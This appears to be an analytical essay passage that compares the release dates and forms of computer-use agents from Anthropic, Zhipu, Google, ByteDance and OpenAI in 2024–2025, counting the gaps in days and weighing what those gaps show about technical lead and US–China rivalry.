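1. Claude could carry out tasks by operating a desktop through its screen, so it was a computer-use agent. But the model only output commands, and developers had to supply the program and the machine that carried them out.
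2. Any programmer with an account could use it from 22 October 2024, so Anthropic had released it. But most people cannot program, and they could not use it at all.
3. None of the other four companies had released a computer-use agent by then. But Zhipu had already published CogAgent and had helped to develop AutoWebGLM, a web agent.

The objection to calling Claude an agent fits how some companies use the word. In March 2025 OpenAI defined agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users" and presented its computer-use tool as a building block for them. By this definition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released parts for agents when they opened their models to developers.

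If a model that can choose the right clicks counts as an agent, then Zhipu was first, with the original CogAgent.

Anthropic released Claude together with a demonstration program to run it. In *Google I/O 2025*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2025), described agents as systems that combine advanced AI models "with access to tools". Claude met that description as soon as a developer started the program. The original CogAgent did not, because it came without such a program.

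The objection that only programmers could use the beta is weaker. Many products are meant for programmers, and they count as released even if the general public cannot use them.

The AI Agent Index's *AutoWebGLM* entry describes an automated web navigation agent and dates the first version of its code to 3 April 2024, 202 days before Anthropic's beta. Zhang lists AutoWebGLM among the steps in Zhipu's work on agents, although the index names Tsinghua University and others as the developers. Anyone who counts research code as a release could therefore put Zhipu first without mentioning AutoGLM.

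The main reason not to count AutoWebGLM is that its developers published it alongside a research paper and do not seem to have offered it to the public as a product or service. If research code were enough, natbot, from 2022, would count too. Excluding research code is a judgement about what "release" should mean, and it favours Anthropic.

### The case for Zhipu

Zhipu's case starts from a stricter view of what an agent is:

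1. An agent has to be ready for ordinary users, and Claude's beta was not. But Willison had it running on launch day with a single command.
2. AutoGLM could do enough different things to count as an agent. But the public browser plugin offered only "select" web capabilities.
3. People outside Zhipu could use AutoGLM from 25 October 2024. But the phone agent was open only to testers Zhipu had approved.
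4. None of the other four companies had released a finished agent by then. This is hard to dispute, since Google did not begin its invited trial of Project Mariner until 47 days later.

An agent does not have to work on every website to count, as long as it chooses its own steps.

Liu and colleagues recorded AutoGLM using sites for restaurant bookings, programming projects, shopping, maps, social media and academic journals. The public plugin may have done less than the system in these recordings, but it probably qualifies as a computer-use agent. Apart from the plugin, Zhipu had only an invited trial in October 2024.

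Counting invited trials would not put Zhipu ahead of Anthropic, because the six companies that tried Claude's computer use early must have had access by 22 October. Zhipu could answer that these companies were working with a component rather than a finished agent. The dispute would then again depend on whether Claude's beta was an agent.

Whether an invited trial counts as a release matters more for Google. Pichai said of Project Mariner in May 2025 that the company had "released it as an early research prototype in December". The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry lists the agent as "Not deployed" and gives the December date as the start of a waitlist. By the index's standard, Google's first release came on 20 May 2025, when US subscribers could buy access. That was 210 days after Anthropic's beta, while the December prototype came 50 days after it.

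Anthropic was first under the broad definition of a computer-use agent, because developers could already give tasks to Claude's beta on 22 October. Zhipu's case for being first depends mainly on treating that beta as unfinished. Of the five companies, Zhipu has the best claim to the first finished agent for people who do not program.

### The gaps in days

Counting from Anthropic's beta on 22 October 2024, the headline gaps are:

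- 3 days to Zhipu's AutoGLM
- 50 days to Google's Project Mariner
- 91 days to ByteDance's UI-TARS
- 93 days to OpenAI's Operator
- 350 days to Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

All five companies had therefore let at least some outsiders use an agent within 93 days. But this list mixes very different kinds of access. Comparing releases of the same kind gives longer gaps, and Anthropic comes first in only one of the five rows:

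| Form of release | First | Next | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer beta | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | OpenAI, 11 March 2025 | 140 |
| Public browser plugin | Zhipu, 25 October 2024 | Anthropic, 24 November 2025 | 395 |
| Invited trial, announced publicly | Zhipu, 25 October 2024 | Google, 11 December 2024 | 47 |
| Open weights | Zhipu, 20 December 2024 | ByteDance, 21 January 2025 | 32 |
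| Research preview | OpenAI, 23 January 2025 | Google, 20 May 2025 | 117 |

Some of these pairs match only roughly. Anthropic's browser extension required a Max subscription in November 2025, whereas anyone could install Zhipu's plugin. The open-weights row starts with CogAgent-9B, which came with an example application for running it as an agent. The row leaves out the original CogAgent for the reason given earlier.

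#### Access for developers

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI among developers was 140 days, longer than the headline gap of 93 days. Google followed 210 days after OpenAI.

OpenAI's release was also open only to selected developers in its higher usage tiers. If a developer beta counts only when any programmer with an account can use it, Google comes second and the gap grows from 140 days to 350. Google had given a few companies access earlier. In May 2025 Pichai named Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which both sell office automation software, as trusted testers already building with Mariner's capabilities.

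#### Access for people who do not program

For people who do not program, the order is very different. These are the dates on which each company first offered them an agent without having to approve them individually:

- 25 October 2024: Zhipu's browser plugin
- 23 January 2025: OpenAI's Operator, 90 days after Zhipu
- 20 May 2025: Google's Project Mariner, 207 days after Zhipu
- 12 June 2025: ByteDance's free remote agents, 230 days after Zhipu
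- 24 November 2025: Anthropic's Chrome extension, 395 days after Zhipu.

Anthropic is still last if its August 2025 pilot counts, but its gap falls to 305 days. The two earliest US products were expensive. Operator cost $200 a month, and heise online's *Google I/O* lists the plan that included Mariner at $250.

If Zhipu's plugin was too limited to count, first place on this list is almost a tie. Zhipu opened its desktop agent, GLM-PC, to the public on 23 January 2025, the same day as Operator.

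#### Desktops and phones

The companies also started with different devices. Anthropic's beta could control a whole desktop, and Zhipu had nothing comparable until 38 days later, when it began an invitation-only trial of GLM-PC. People without an invitation had to wait until Zhipu published CogAgent-9B, 59 days after Anthropic's beta.

Zhipu was first on phones with AutoGLM, and ByteDance followed 88 days later with UI-TARS. Google appears to have been the first of the three US companies to present a computer-use model as promising for phones, with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, 347 days after AutoGLM.

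### Time zones

Anthropic launched three calendar days before Zhipu, but Beijing was 15 hours ahead of California in October 2024, so the gap was probably less than 72 hours. If both companies launched at 10 am local time, it was 57 hours. Going by the dates alone, Anthropic was first by between 33 and 81 hours.

In January 2025 China was 16 hours ahead of California, which lengthened ByteDance's lead over OpenAI. If both companies launched at the same local time, UI-TARS came out 64 hours before Operator, rather than the 48 hours between their calendar dates.

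Time zones could affect the order only for GLM-PC and Operator. When it is 8 am on 23 January in California, it is midnight in Beijing, the start of 24 January. If OpenAI launched Operator after that, Zhipu had opened GLM-PC first.

The uncertainty about AutoGLM's release date matters more than the time zone. The date on the researchers' project page is 28 October, which would put the release six days after Claude's beta instead of three.

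### What the gaps show about who was ahead

Three days cannot show that Anthropic was technically ahead of Zhipu. A company can have a working agent for weeks or months before it releases it, so the gap between two releases has two parts:

gap between releases = gap between working systems + difference in waiting times

Anthropic launched its agent three days before Zhipu, but Zhipu may have had a working agent first. If Anthropic had one 30 days before its launch and Zhipu had one 60 days before its own, Zhipu's agent worked 27 days before Anthropic's. If Anthropic waited 60 days and Zhipu 30, Anthropic's agent worked 33 days before Zhipu's. These waiting times are invented, but nothing the companies have published rules out either case.

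Anthropic and Zhipu certainly both waited for some time, since six companies were already using Claude's beta and Zhipu's plugin was in two browser stores. Three days is only about 0.5% of the year and a half Zhipu says it had spent on AutoGLM.

Longer gaps can mislead in the same way. Google released a computer-use model to developers 350 days after Anthropic, but its testers were using Mariner after only 50. Google was therefore not 350 days behind in building an agent, though it may have needed the other 300 days to make a model reliable or safe enough for developers. OpenAI reportedly held Operator back because of prompt injection, so its 93-day gap may also include a deliberate delay.

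A release date is better evidence that a company had a working agent than that its rivals did not. All five companies had working agents by late January 2025, so none could have had a very long lead unless it had kept one private for many months before Anthropic's launch.

#### The United States and China

The dates do not show that US companies as a group were ahead of Chinese ones. The three US companies made their first releases 0, 50 and 93 days after 22 October 2024, an average of 47.7 days. The two Chinese companies made theirs after 3 and 91 days, an average of 47 days.

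That near-tie is partly luck, because with only five companies, one disputed date can change the result. If Google's date is 20 May 2025, as the AI Agent Index's treatment of Mariner implies, the US average rises to 101 days and the Chinese companies appear far ahead. If AutoWebGLM counts as Zhipu's first release, their lead grows further. Neither change would mean that Chinese engineers were more capable, since both depend only on what counts as a release.

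The form of release differed by country. US companies were first to offer a developer beta and a research preview, while Chinese companies were first to offer a public plugin and open weights. This probably had more to do with how the companies wanted to reach users than with what they could build. Anthropic already sold its models to programmers through an API, and OpenAI already had ChatGPT subscribers. ByteDance was not selling access to UI-TARS when it launched, so it had less to lose by giving the model away.

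The companies also did not always compete for the same users. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their products in China, so Anthropic's three-day lead made no difference to someone in Beijing who wanted an agent to order lunch on Meituan.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point about AI in general in August 2025, in remarks that Zhang reported. Altman distinguished between research, products and the computing capacity to run models, and thought China could probably build that capacity faster. He doubted that the rivalry was "as simple as: Is the U.S. or China ahead?" Altman was also warning that the United States might be underestimating China, so he was not a neutral observer. But his distinction is useful for computer-use agents, because a launch date shows when a company offered a product and is only indirect evidence of its research.
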